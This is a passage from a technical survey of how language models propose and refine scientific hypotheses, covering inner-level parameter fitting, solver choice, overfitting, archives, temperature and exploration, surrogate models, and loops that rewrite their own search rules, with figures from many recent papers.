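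Bayesian inference estimates a probability distribution over unknown quantities. Here the language model writes a change of variables that makes the distribution easier to handle, and the inner level fits the constants in that change of variables. For a banana-shaped distribution, Gallego reports a rise from −74 to −13 on a measure of approximation quality, where higher is better, and attributes it to tuning one number without changing the structure. The appendix makes that explanation less certain, because it gives −66 for the printed version of the transformation after fitting and −13 for a variant with separate numbers for each coordinate.

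Some Bayesian tasks were ties because NUTS, a standard sampling method, already tunes how it stretches and shrinks the variables during its warm-up. A transformation that only stretched, shrank or mixed them therefore made almost no difference.

Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), using a small language model that wrote controllers for simulated machines. Their program replaces every number in the model's code with a free parameter and fits them all. Rewards rose on all five tasks, from 533 to 591 for swinging up a pendulum and from 34 to 153 for a four-legged robot. The Scientific Generative Agent's results also collapsed when it lost its inner fit, so the general benefit is well supported. The evidence that the benefit is proportional to the average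 gap is much weaker.

### Choosing a solver

The best solver depends mainly on whether gradients are available and how long an evaluation takes. For y = ax², the error is 32.7(a − 2)², and its slope at a = 1 is −65.3. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size and subtracts the result from a. With a step size of 0.01, a goes from 1 to 1.65 and then to 1.88. With a step size of 0.04, a jumps to 3.6 and gets further from 2 at every step.

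BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, also estimates how quickly the slope changes. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) gives its update as

new θ = θ − H∇L

where ∇L is the gradient and H approximates the inverse of the curvature. The curvature here is 65.3. With H = 1/65.3, a single step from a = 1 lands exactly on 2.

Many programs have no useful gradient, for example because they contain yes-or-no decisions. CMA-ES needs only scores. It draws a batch of parameter settings from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, moves the centre towards the better ones and reshapes the spread. Bayesian optimisation also needs only scores, but it builds a statistical model of them and uses it to pick each new setting. The main options compare as follows:

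| Solver | What it needs | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear least squares | Parameters that only multiply fixed terms, like a in ax² | One direct calculation, which finds the overall best fit |
| Adam | Gradients and a step size | Many small steps; can stop at a local optimum |
| BFGS | Gradients | Usually fewer steps; can stop at a local optimum |
| Levenberg–Marquardt | The gradient of the error at each data point | Accurate for curve fitting; steps cost more with more parameters |
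| Nelder–Mead | Scores | Suits a few parameters; often needs several starts |
| CMA-ES | Scores | Tens to hundreds of evaluations; weaker beyond a few dozen parameters |
| Bayesian optimisation | Scores | Few evaluations, but more computation to choose each one |
| NUTS | Gradients of a log-probability | Many evaluations; returns a range of plausible values |

Dos Reis and colleagues found that no solver was best on every problem they tested. Levenberg–Marquardt tended to be the most accurate, while two broad random searches, differential evolution and dual annealing, did consistently worse than the others.

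All the local methods are sensitive to their starting values. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) reports that PySR by default made eight attempts to fit each expression from random starts, and still occasionally misjudged a good expression because of a poor fit. A language model's guess can help even when it is imprecise. In *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), which tunes the four settings of an industrial controller, Nelder–Mead could not find the right region from naive starting values but could refine the model's suggestions.

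Fitting can also make a program worse. The 24-evaluation tuning by Pelleriti and colleagues lowered the scores of 6 out of 36 programs. Mao and colleagues prevent this by restoring the initial constants if they were better than the final ones.

### When one evaluation is a training run

Gallego estimates that fitting multiplies the time a search takes by about 1 + Be/c, where B is the number of evaluations per fit, e is the time per evaluation and c is the time per proposal. If a proposal takes two minutes and an evaluation one second, 100 evaluations per fit add 83 per cent to the search time. To avoid this delay, Bosio and colleagues fit one batch of programs on CPUs while the language model writes the next batch on GPUs.

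If each evaluation is a five-minute training run, the same 100 evaluations take more than eight hours. Fitting 80 proposals, as the Scientific Generative Agent did, would take about 28 days on one machine.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for tuning 14 settings used to train a small language model. Each evaluation trained the model for five minutes, and each method had 24 hours, enough for roughly 300 full runs. The score was the trained model's prediction error, which started at about 0.991. TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation, reached 0.9768 on average and CMA-ES 0.9785. A language model choosing values for the same settings reached 0.9904, worse than random choice at 0.9873. Claude Opus 4.6, which could edit the training code, did about as well as TPE. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid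 in which Opus 4.6 received the current state of CMA-ES and chose about 30 per cent of the trials.

That day of computing fitted the settings of essentially one structure. A search over many structures has to use less computing for each one, and Gallego suggests using a solver that needs fewer evaluations or sharing the tuning work between structures. Stopping each fit early would also help, but Dong warns that short inner training changes the objective. A structure that is quick to fit can then outrank a better one that is slow to fit. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that replaces most real evaluations with stand-ins that take little computing. A language model writes the stand-ins as programs, and the system fits their free numbers to the real results collected so far.

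### One loss or two

When both levels minimise the same loss L, the nested problem has the same solution as a single joint one:

min over E of (min over θ of L(E, θ)) = min over E and θ together of L(E, θ)

For a given E, no θ has a lower loss than the best-fitting one, so choosing the E with the lowest fitted loss finds the best pair overall. Ma et al. and Gallego call their problems bilevel, but both problems have this form. Nesting makes the search easier because each kind of variable can be handled by a suitable method, but it does not change which hypothesis is best.

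In the stronger sense, a bilevel problem has two different objectives. *Bilevel Optimization based on Iterative Approximation of Multiple Mappings* (2017) describes the two levels as a leader and a follower, as in game theory, whose objectives generally differ. The leader must then anticipate how the follower will optimise its own objective. The definition also needs a rule for ties, since two answers that are equally good for the follower may not be equally good for the leader. Neither complication arises when both levels share the same loss.

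*DARTS* is bilevel in this sense, because its inner level fits the parameters to minimise training error and its outer level chooses the architecture to minimise held-out error. Minimising held-out error over the parameters and architecture together would be a different problem, because the parameters would then be fitted to the held-out data too. Some systems also let an outer loop rewrite the objective itself.

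### Fitting the noise

When the data contain errors, a shared loss can rank a formula that fits those errors above the true law. Suppose the true law is y = 2x², but the measurements at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 2.3, 7.6 and 18.2. The best fit of y = ax² has a ≈ 2.005 and a mean squared error of 0.10. The longer formula y = ax² + bx + c can pass through all three points exactly, so its error is 0 and it ranks higher.

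At x = 4, the true value is 32, the short formula predicts 32.1 and the long one predicts 34.1. If the outer level judges the fitted formulas on this fourth point, their squared errors are about 0.007 and 4.4, so it chooses the right structure. A poor solver might have missed the long formula's exact fit and given it a worse score. A stronger solver finds that fit every time, so better fitting makes held-out data more necessary.

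Gallego has the solver optimise an average score over several cases, so that a fit cannot succeed on one lucky case. Gallego also runs a separate held-out test only once, on the final choice, and never includes it in a prompt. If the outer level instead compared hundreds of structures on the same held-out points, some would do well by chance. Dong lists such reuse of held-out data among the causes of overfitting.

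Pelleriti and colleagues measured overfitting in searches for competitive programming solutions, where a public score guided the search and a private test set was withheld. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they were tested on. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

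## The outer level: how the language model proposes and revises hypotheses

Fitting shows how good a structure can be, and the language model then proposes the next one. Its proposals depend heavily on the contents of the prompt. LLM-SR, a symbolic regression system from 2024, is a simple example of the whole cycle.

### One revision in LLM-SR

One of LLM-SR's test problems is the growth rate of the bacterium *E. coli*. The data give the rate at different values of four variables: population density B, nutrient concentration S, temperature T and acidity pH. Besides an instruction and a description of the problem, the prompt includes the code that will fit and score each proposal, followed by earlier functions. At the start there is only one of these, a plain weighted sum:

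growth rate = p₀B + p₁S + p₂T + p₃pH + p₄

The p's are parameters without values. The prompt then gives the start of a second function, labelled as an improved version of the first, and the model has to write the rest. In the starting prompts that Shojaee and colleagues print, this label is the only hint about quality, and there are no numerical scores. Once the archive has filled up, each prompt shows two earlier functions.

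The model replies with what Shojaee and colleagues call a skeleton, a Python function with numbered slots in place of the constants. LLM-SR asks for four skeletons per prompt, at a temperature of 0.8. Biologists usually write this growth rate as a product of four factors, one for each variable, so a useful revision would replace the sum with a product.

The program then runs each skeleton and discards any that crashes, takes more than 30 seconds or uses more than 2 gigabytes of memory. It allows at most ten parameters, to limit overfitting, and fits them with BFGS. The alternative, Adam, did slightly worse, which Shojaee and colleagues attribute to the language model being better at writing code for the BFGS version.

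The archive is split into ten populations, or "islands", to keep the search from settling on one idea too early. Both examples in a prompt come from the same island, and a new function joins that island only if it beats the island's best score so far. The archive therefore keeps no record of functions that failed or fell just short.

A full run of LLM-SR has about 2,500 rounds, or roughly 10,000 proposals. Shojaee and colleagues measured the error as a fraction of the variation in the data, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. On *E. coli* data outside the range used for fitting, LLM-SR had an error of 0.026 with GPT-3.5 and 0.004 with Mixtral. PySR, which ran for over two million iterations, had an error of 1.01.

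Removing parts of the system also raised its error, though this was tested on only one problem, an invented oscillator. The full system's error was 0.0000002. It rose to 0.10 without repeated revision, and to 0.38 when the language model had to write the numbers in its formulas itself. Removing the description of the problem also raised the error considerably, while limiting the model to one-line formulas raised it less.

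### What the model learns from a failed attempt

A single score shows how wrong a hypothesis is but not where. The best straight line for the falling ball has a loss of about 45, which doesn't suggest the right formula. The error at each point is more useful. The line is too high by 7.9 and 5.7 metres at the first two points and too low by 6.4 metres at the third, so the true curve must bend upwards. Feedback can include these individual errors as well as the score. It can also include more detail about the fitting. The Scientific Generative Agent returns the loss curve, which helps to distinguish a wrong structure from a fit that only needed more steps.

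A more ambitious approach is to have the model predict the result of each test and then explain any difference from the actual result. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built such a system to write a program that finds motifs, the short DNA patterns to which particular proteins bind. In each round the model, GLM-4.7, wrote a hypothesis and a predicted range for the score, changed the program, and received results for each of 15 test cases. It then had to reconcile its prediction with the outcome.

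The system produced a program that beat STREME, a standard tool for the task. Smith then tested which parts of the method had helped, by running reduced versions ten times each. The scores below are the averages of the best result after 15 attempts:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Minimal prompt: the problem, the scoring interface, a starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Full method without reconciling predictions and results | 0.854 |
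| No scientific-method steps, results for each case | 0.846 |
| Full method without predictions | 0.843 |
| Full method with a bare score | 0.832 |
| No scientific-method steps, bare score | 0.811 |
| Full method | 0.794 |

The full method came last. In the versions that kept the predictions, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32 to 61 per cent of the time. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and predictions did not improve during a run. The full method used about 111 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, mostly to reread its own notes, while the minimal prompt used 6.9 million.

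The evidence on case-by-case results is mixed. The full method scored lower with them, while the version without the scientific steps scored higher. With ten runs each, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.063 or more, so neither difference is settled. Smith's appendix also contradicts the main text about whether the version without the scientific steps received case-by-case results. Smith had at first suspected that these results were the most important ingredient. During an early search, a fault deleted them before the model could read them, and 49 runs in a row brought no improvement. The search recovered after Smith fixed the fault, but the test data, the instructions and other parts of the system changed at the same time.

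The gap between the minimal prompt and the full method is large enough to trust, at least for this model and this task. Even so, seven of the ten versions that Smith tested did not beat the best of 15 independent attempts. The minimal prompt did beat it, but this advantage disappeared on a separate test with 53 proteins, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best independent attempt scored 0.876.

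### When the prompt grows too long

The prompt also keeps growing if every round adds its hypotheses and results. Lv, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Exploiting Edited Large Language Models as General Scientific Optimizers*, argue that this defeats the purpose of the feedback, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. In their experiments, some methods improved while the prompt was short, then fluctuated without improving further. Results also varied with small changes in wording. Over five prompts with the same meaning, the Scientific Generative Agent's error on a linear material was 55.4 ± 43.9.

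Their system, GSO, puts the feedback into the model's weights instead. Suppose the task is to find a short route through several cities, and the simulator reports that one route has length 108. The program turns this into a fact with three parts: the route, the relation "has distance of", and 108. It then changes the weights in the layers where the model appears to store facts, by solving a least-squares problem:

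choose W to minimise the sum of ‖Ws − o‖² over old and new facts

W is a table of weights, s is the list of numbers that represents the subject of a fact, and o is the list that represents the correct answer. Including the old facts limits the damage to what the model had already learned. The model can then use the result without having it in the prompt.

With Llama 3 8B, GSO reached an error of 20.1 on a non-linear material, compared with 141.5 without the editing step and 150.0 for the Scientific Generative Agent. These figures don't clearly show that long prompts are the problem. The Scientific Generative Agent also relies on its prompt, yet GSO without editing did worse than it on six of the seven tasks, so something else may have been wrong with that version of GSO. Lv and colleagues call GSO bi-level, but its simulator only evaluates solutions, and their equations contain no inner fit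 of free parameters.

All six models in the main experiments were small, with 6 to 13 billion weights, and the method cannot work on models whose weights are private. A simpler remedy is to keep the prompt short. LLM-SR includes two earlier hypotheses in the prompt, the Scientific Generative Agent includes five, and Smith's most successful version included only the last attempt.

### Archives, written lessons and changed weights

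If the prompt is short, the information carried over from earlier rounds must be chosen well. An archive like LLM-SR's supplies successful hypotheses, but the language model has to infer why they succeeded, and it can repeat an error that the archive didn't record.

*SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds written lessons to some of the prompts. The system keeps an archive of up to 50 programs and a separate history of every attempt, including those that crashed. After every 50 evaluations, an inexpensive model rewrites a note of at most 500 words on what to preserve, which directions seem exhausted and which errors recur. On a problem about packing circles into a rectangle, the note included advice to check for empty lists and keep every radius above a tiny minimum. Only about 35 per cent of the prompts include the note, so that the proposals do not all follow the same advice.

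Between 5 and 8 per cent of SpecEvo's programs failed to run, compared with 13 to 25 per cent for LEVI, another system that combines cheap and expensive models. Removing the note lowered the score by 3.8 per cent on the circle problem and by 6.1 per cent on a problem about placing points in a triangle. Using a fixed note was about as bad as having none on the circle problem (a loss of 3.5 per cent) and worse on the triangle problem (8.3 per cent), apparently because advice that helps early in a search can hinder it later.

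Ha and colleagues also tested SpecEvo on the invented equations in LLM-SRBench, the benchmark of 239 problems. Rival methods needed 43 to 65 per cent more evaluations to match the fit that SpecEvo reached after 500. The experiments that removed the note covered only the two geometry problems, so they do not show how much of this advantage came from the lessons. SpecEvo also uses GPT-5 at regular intervals to make larger changes.

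The most expensive option is test-time training, in which the program keeps training the model during the search so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring proposals. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, compared it with a written memory of practical guidelines and reusable strategies. The tasks were mathematical constructions, most of them aimed at tightening a bound on some constant. For two of these tasks, with the model Qwen3-8B, they report:

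| Carried between rounds | Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | Erdős overlap problem (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 0.9448 | 0.380957 |
| Archive and trained weights | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Archive and written memory | 0.9492 | 0.380927 |
| All three | 0.9441 | 0.380944 |

Memory beat training in all nine comparisons, across three models and five tasks. In the three cases where resource use was measured, memory needed 83 to 85 per cent less computation and about half the time, not counting evaluation. Using both was worse than using memory alone, and on the autocorrelation problem it was slightly worse than using neither.

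Most of the margins are tiny, and Liu and colleagues took the scores for training from earlier papers instead of rerunning it. Some of their own results come from a single run. The saving in computation is much more convincing than the ranking by score. These tasks also have exact scores, whereas a memory built from noisy measurements could collect false lessons.

### Discovery or recall?

A language model may propose the right law because the data led it there or because the law was in its training text. One of the older test problems concerns the brightness I where two light waves meet. In LLM-SR's test, the prompt named the variables: the brightness of each wave, I₁ and I₂, and the difference in phase δ. At the first attempt, and without any feedback from the data, the model wrote

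I = p₀√(I₁I₂) cos δ + p₁I₁ + p₂I₂ + p₃

The textbook law has p₀ = 2, p₁ = p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, so only the fitting remained. The problem comes from a standard set based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Shojaee and colleagues found that LLM-SR reached low errors on this set within 20 rounds, often in the first. They also found that Mixtral gave the Feynman formulas a higher probability than the formulas in the new problems they had created. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) likewise warns that strong results on the older benchmarks may partly reflect memorisation.

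Recall is useful to a scientist, and LLM-SR depends on it. But a test that a model can pass by recall alone doesn't show how the search would do on an unknown law. The Scientific Generative Agent's tests included an imaginary material as an early attempt to avoid this problem, and LLM-SRBench is a much larger attempt.

LLM-SRBench disguises 111 known equations by exchanging an input with the output. Applied to the two light waves, this could turn a formula for brightness into one for the phase difference:

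cos δ = (I − I₁ − I₂) / (2√(I₁I₂))

A computer algebra program solves each equation for the new output, and GPT-4o writes a new description of the problem. Shojaee and colleagues kept the new formulas about as complex as the originals, so that length would not explain any extra difficulty. They also dropped problems that a language model could solve without data, though GPT-4o-mini still solved a few of the remaining problems that way.

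For the other 128 problems, GPT-4o listed familiar terms for a topic and then generated unfamiliar ones. For the rate of a chemical reaction, for example, a familiar term is −kA² and an unfamiliar one is kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration. A program combined terms of both kinds and checked that a numerical solver could solve the resulting equation. GPT-4o assessed whether the equation was new, and two experts checked that it was plausible. This guards against simple recall, but another language model may still readily propose the terms that GPT-4o generated.

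The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of problems for which a system finds an equation with the right structure. GPT-4o compares the proposed equation with the true one after removing the constants, so different ways of writing the same formula count as equal. On a sample of 130 answers, it agreed with human judges 94.6 per cent of the time. A separate score measures how well the equation predicts.

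Each system could make 1,000 calls to the language model per problem. The best results of 2025 were 31.5 per cent on the disguised equations, by LLM-SR, and 28.1 per cent on the invented ones. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, all small or old by the standards of late 2026.

### Results from 2026

Newer figures for LLM-SRBench are hard to compare with the older ones. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports symbolic accuracies below 10 per cent for all the methods it compares. It uses GPT-5 as the judge and adds instructions to the prompt, because the judge had sometimes altered the constants in the true equation before comparing. The drop from the earlier figure of about 30 per cent may be due as much to the judging as to the methods.

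SciLaws-Bench is a better guide to current models. In September 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* introduced this benchmark of 118 problems from published science. In one of its two settings, the hidden law is a published formula with new terms added. In an earthquake problem, for example, an added term might describe how rock absorbs shaking over distance. The model starts without data, chooses which measurements to request from a simulator, and has up to 30 turns to find the law.

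The scoring gives 50 points for the published formula, 75 for that formula with most of the new terms, and 100 for the complete structure. A model that recalled every published formula and discovered nothing else would average 50 points. GPT-6 averaged 72.5 points, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7 and GPT-5.5 58.3. The other eleven models averaged about 52 points or less, including GPT-4o-mini, which produced some of the 2025 results on LLM-SRBench and averaged 33.5.

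The benchmark also tests recall directly. Each model saw only the names and meanings of the variables and wrote the formula five times. A law counted as recalled if at least three attempts matched the published version. Of the 118 laws, 11 were recalled by every one of the fourteen models and 46 by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1 per cent, yet it scored almost 14 points below GPT-6 on the hidden laws. Better recall of the published formulas therefore cannot explain GPT-6's lead.

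## Exploiting and exploring

In each round, the Scientific Generative Agent always generates four proposals at a temperature of 0.5 to exploit and twelve at 1.0 to explore. All sixteen come from the same prompt, so the two groups differ only in temperature.

### What temperature does to one choice

Before a language model picks the next piece of text, it gives every candidate piece a number, the logit, which is higher for likelier pieces. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

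p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the options. Suppose the next term in an equation has three options, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1.0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, dividing by T doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent.

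If the least likely option is the right one, at least one of the sixteen proposals has to pick it. The chance of that is 1 minus the chance that all sixteen miss. For the mixed rule this is 1 − 0.910¹² × 0.984⁴, or 70 per cent.

Unlikely options are often mistakes, however. Suppose instead that a program involves ten choices like this one, and that the least likely option would crash the simulator every time. A bold proposal would then run 39 per cent of the time and a cautious one 85 per cent. The two suppositions give:

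| Sixteen proposals | Chance that at least one picks the rare option | Programs that run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All bold | 78% | 6.2 |
| Four cautious, twelve bold | 70% | 8.1 |
| All cautious | 23% | 13.6 |

In this example, the mixed rule is slightly less likely to find a rare idea but produces about two more working programs.

### Bold only, cautious only, or both

To test the mixed rule, Ma and colleagues ran the system with bold proposals alone. On task (b), the plasticine-like solid, more of the simulations were invalid and the final loss was 0.39, compared with 0.21 under the mixed rule. The relative difference was largest on task (a), where the loss was 3.0 × 10⁻³ with bold proposals alone and 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ with the mixed rule. Bold-only search tied on task (d) and was only slightly better on task (h), with a loss of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 3.6 × 10⁻⁵.

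On task (b) they also tried cautious proposals alone. Most of these ran, but the final loss was worse than with cautious and bold proposals together. Cautious proposals often repeated earlier solutions, while bold ones were often invalid or too random to give useful feedback.

The evidence for the rule is modest. Several of the gaps are small, such as 0.066 against 0.060 on task (c), and each version ran only five times. Ma and colleagues say the gap is over 50 per cent on hard tasks such as (b) and (f), but the losses they report for (f), 0.15 and 0.11, differ by only about a third. They call the ratio of one cautious proposal to three bold ones a rule of thumb. Comparing it with the two extremes supports using a mixture but doesn't show that this ratio is better than others.

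### The same idea in different words

Temperature is a crude control because it acts on tokens, not on hypotheses. The formulas ax² + bx and bx + ax² are different strings, but after fitting they are the same law with the same loss. New variable names and comments also make a proposal look different without changing its predictions. A proposal sampled at high temperature can therefore take a full round of fitting and only repeat a hypothesis already in the archive. Changing x² to x³, however, gives a new law by altering one character.

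Raising the temperature also never changes the order of the options. In the example above, the option with logit 0 stays the least likely at every temperature, and its probability never reaches one third. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves a similar result for a temperature that acts on whole answers. Such a temperature redistributes probability among the answers the model could already give, without adding new answers or changing their order, so a law to which the model gives almost no probability remains hard to reach.

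Experiments on fiction suggest that raising the temperature may do little to change a model's larger choices. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to write more varied stories. At a temperature of 0.8, its stories were far more varied than those of the comparison model, even when that model ran at 1.2. Raising the trained model's temperature slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone, but hardly affected genre. If the same is true of equations, a higher temperature will change the notation more readily than the mechanism.

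According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), variety helps most near the start of an answer, and forcing it late tends to lower quality. In a program, the early lines often settle the approach, while the later ones mainly have to be correct. A fixed temperature treats both the same way. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, objects more broadly that current agents explore randomly rather than out of curiosity.

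Other methods work on whole hypotheses by changing which earlier ones appear in the prompt, which proposals are scored, or what kind of revision the model is asked to make. Whether any of these methods beats independent sampling with the same compute is a separate question.

### Separate populations

An archive that keeps only the highest-scoring hypotheses tends to fill up with close variants of one. LLM-SR divides its archive into ten islands to counter this. But if the islands were completely separate, a good idea on one couldn't help the others.

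*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a compromise in which the islands form a ring. After a set number of attempts on an island, the system collects the best programs from the two neighbouring islands and selects the highest-scoring fraction. It adds any that are new to the island to that island's next summary and labels them with their origin. The language model working on that island can then build on one of them, but does not have to.

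Islands do not guarantee variety. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in circle-packing tests, two ordinary islands became similar and each supplied half of the best programs. In another method with two pools, one pool got stuck at low scores and supplied none of the best programs. The paper's own method, EvoDiverse, keeps a "cold" pool and a "hot" pool, by analogy with temperature. These pools stayed different, and the cold one supplied 68 per cent of the best programs.

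### Archives sampled for variety

MAP-Elites enforces variety within a single archive. The user chooses a few features that a computer can measure, such as the length of a program, and divides their ranges into a grid. The system assigns each scored program to the cell that matches its features, and keeps it only if the cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. The total score over all cells can therefore never fall, as *GAE* (2026) notes.

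Suppose the grid for a falling ball has one cell each for formulas with one, two and three parameters. A ranked list of five formulas might hold five small corrections to ax², all with three parameters. The grid would keep only the best of these, plus the best one- and two-parameter formulas, even if those fit less well.

OpenEvolve, the open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, uses such a grid to build each prompt. It picks one program as the parent to revise and adds a few others from the grid as inspiration. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) lists other parts of OpenEvolve, including islands and epsilon-greedy exploration. Epsilon-greedy exploration usually means picking the best-looking option most of the time and a random one with a small probability, epsilon.

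The weak point is the choice of features. Length is easy to measure, but two programs of the same length can rest on unrelated ideas. *SeaEvo* (2026) therefore stores a plain-language description of each program's strategy and uses these descriptions to steer the search away from families of solutions that have stopped improving. *ExpEvolve* (2026) treats each idea as an arm in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. It also reserves some proposals for random exploration.

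Proposals used to add variety could have been used to improve the best candidate. In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared several fixed rules on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Rules that kept refining the top candidates did best. A ranked archive improved more slowly, and MAP-Elites also lagged.

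### Tree search and the upper-confidence formula

A search can also record which hypothesis led to which. In a tree search, each hypothesis is a node and its revisions are its children. The program starts from the first hypothesis, follows one branch at each fork until it reaches a hypothesis to revise, and prompts the language model for a revision. It then scores the result and updates the average score of every branch on the path.

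At each fork, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

average score + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that branch, N is the number of times it has passed the fork, and c sets how much it explores. This is an upper-confidence formula. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as a branch collects trials, so a branch can win because its results are good or because it has had few chances.

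Suppose branch A has an average score of 0.70 after 18 trials and branch B has 0.50 after 2. With c = 1, A's value is 0.70 + 0.41 = 1.11 and B's is 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72, so the program tries B. If B's average stays at 0.50, the program goes back to A after seven more trials of B. A larger c would keep it on B for longer.

Averages are not ideal for discovery, because one excellent hypothesis is worth more than many decent ones. A branch with one success and twenty failures can have a low average, so a search can rank branches by their best score instead. The bonus also works without a tree. In one EvoX run, it favoured programs that the search had rarely chosen as parents.

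### Surrogates that state their uncertainty

When each evaluation is expensive, it pays to choose among proposals before scoring them. A surrogate, like the statistical model in Bayesian optimisation, predicts the score of an untested hypothesis from earlier scores. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, pair a language model with a surrogate of a type known as a Gaussian process. For a proposal x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is larger when x is unlike anything tested. Their running example of a selection rule combines the two:

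a(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x)

The constant β sets the weight on uncertainty. With β = 1, a proposal with a prediction of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.75, and one with a prediction of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.20 scores 0.80. The rule selects the second for testing, although ranking by prediction alone would select the first.

One round of the method has five steps:

1. The language model writes a pool of proposals.
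2. The surrogate computes μ and σ for each.
3. The program calculates a(x) and selects one or more proposals.
4. The expensive evaluation scores those and no others.
5. The program adds the results to the surrogate's data and to the next prompt.

Step 3 can select the proposal with the highest value a(x), or it can select at random with probabilities proportional to exp(η a(x)). This is the softmax formula again, with 1/η as the temperature, but the options are now whole hypotheses and the values come from test results. At η = 0, every proposal in the pool is equally likely to be selected, and as η grows, the probability concentrates on the proposal with the highest value.

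Yu and colleagues tested the method on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's public program in which a language model repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model for five minutes. Starting from a prediction error of 1.0069, the original loop reached 0.9767 after about 255 runs and the version with a surrogate reached 0.9342, a reduction 2.4 times as large. They also report that a loop with only a language model levelled off at about 0.956 after 875 experiments. If that loop started from the same error, the reduction with a surrogate was only about 1.4 times as large.

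On this task, ranking by predicted score alone at first did as well as two selection rules that account for uncertainty, but it levelled off at a higher error. The upper-confidence rule did best. It used part of its budget on kinds of program about which the surrogate had little data.

In a second test, the language model proposed molecules to bind KRAS G12D, a mutant protein found in cancers. The evaluation used a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits the protein, and a neural network that predicts activity. On a measure of the best trade-offs between the two scores, the combined method beat a language model without a surrogate by 62 per cent and conventional Bayesian optimisation by 63 per cent.

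Results from Yu and colleagues' system generally improved as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.25, and were best at 1.25. The Scientific Generative Agent's results seem to conflict with this, since bold-only search did worse on most tasks. This is probably because the agent sends every proposal to the simulator, whereas Yu and colleagues' system can write 128 molecules and discard most of them using almost no compute. High temperatures are more useful when a filter can remove the failures with little compute.

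A surrogate can select only from the hypotheses that have been proposed. On a third task, the design of a short stretch of an antibody, the language model had little information about which sequences would bind. Using the surrogate to select from small pools of the model's sequences was only marginally better than using the model alone. The method became competitive with a specialised optimiser when the model instead described a region to search and a separate program generated many sequences within it.

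The surrogate's stated uncertainty also has limits. Yu and colleagues distinguish untested hypotheses that the surrogate can model from those outside its range, where μ and σ are no longer meaningful. Even within that range, allowing for uncertainty did not always help. With small pools of molecules, averaging the two predicted scores worked better than the more elaborate rule. All three tests ran entirely on computers. Choosing laboratory experiments for the information they would give is a related but harder problem.

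### Loops that rewrite their own search rule

All these methods have settings, such as the number of islands or the value of c, and the best setting can change during a search. Some recent systems let a language model rewrite the rule itself. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) call this kind of nesting "bilevel". Their inner level is an entire search, including its proposals, and their outer level changes how that search works.

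The inner loop is a version of Karpathy's autoresearch. A DeepSeek model proposes changes to training settings, each trial trains a network for five minutes, and the program keeps a change only if the error falls. On its own, this loop explored very little. In all three runs it found the same two small improvements within three trials, then kept proposing them, with up to 22 rejections in a row.

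Qu and Lu added two more levels. After every five trials, the same DeepSeek model reviews the record, freezes settings that have stopped helping and suggests others. After every ten trials, it reads the code of the search loop and, in four separate calls, surveys possible search methods, chooses one, specifies it and writes it in Python. The program installs the new code if it loads without an error and otherwise restores the old version.

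One of the methods it wrote was a tabu list, which blocks settings close to those tried recently. Another treated the choice of setting as a bandit problem, and a third forced the search to vary settings it had neglected. Each search had 30 trials and started from an error of about 1.1. It reduced the error by:

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner loop alone | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
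| With reviews | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| With reviews and code rewriting | 0.065 | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.045 |
| With code rewriting, no reviews | 0.001 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.034 |

The large gains came mainly from reducing the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each update. Smaller batches allowed more updates in five minutes. By default the model tried a larger batch first, which failed. The version with only the inner loop never tried a smaller batch, and the version with reviews froze the batch size, which ruled out decreases as well as increases.

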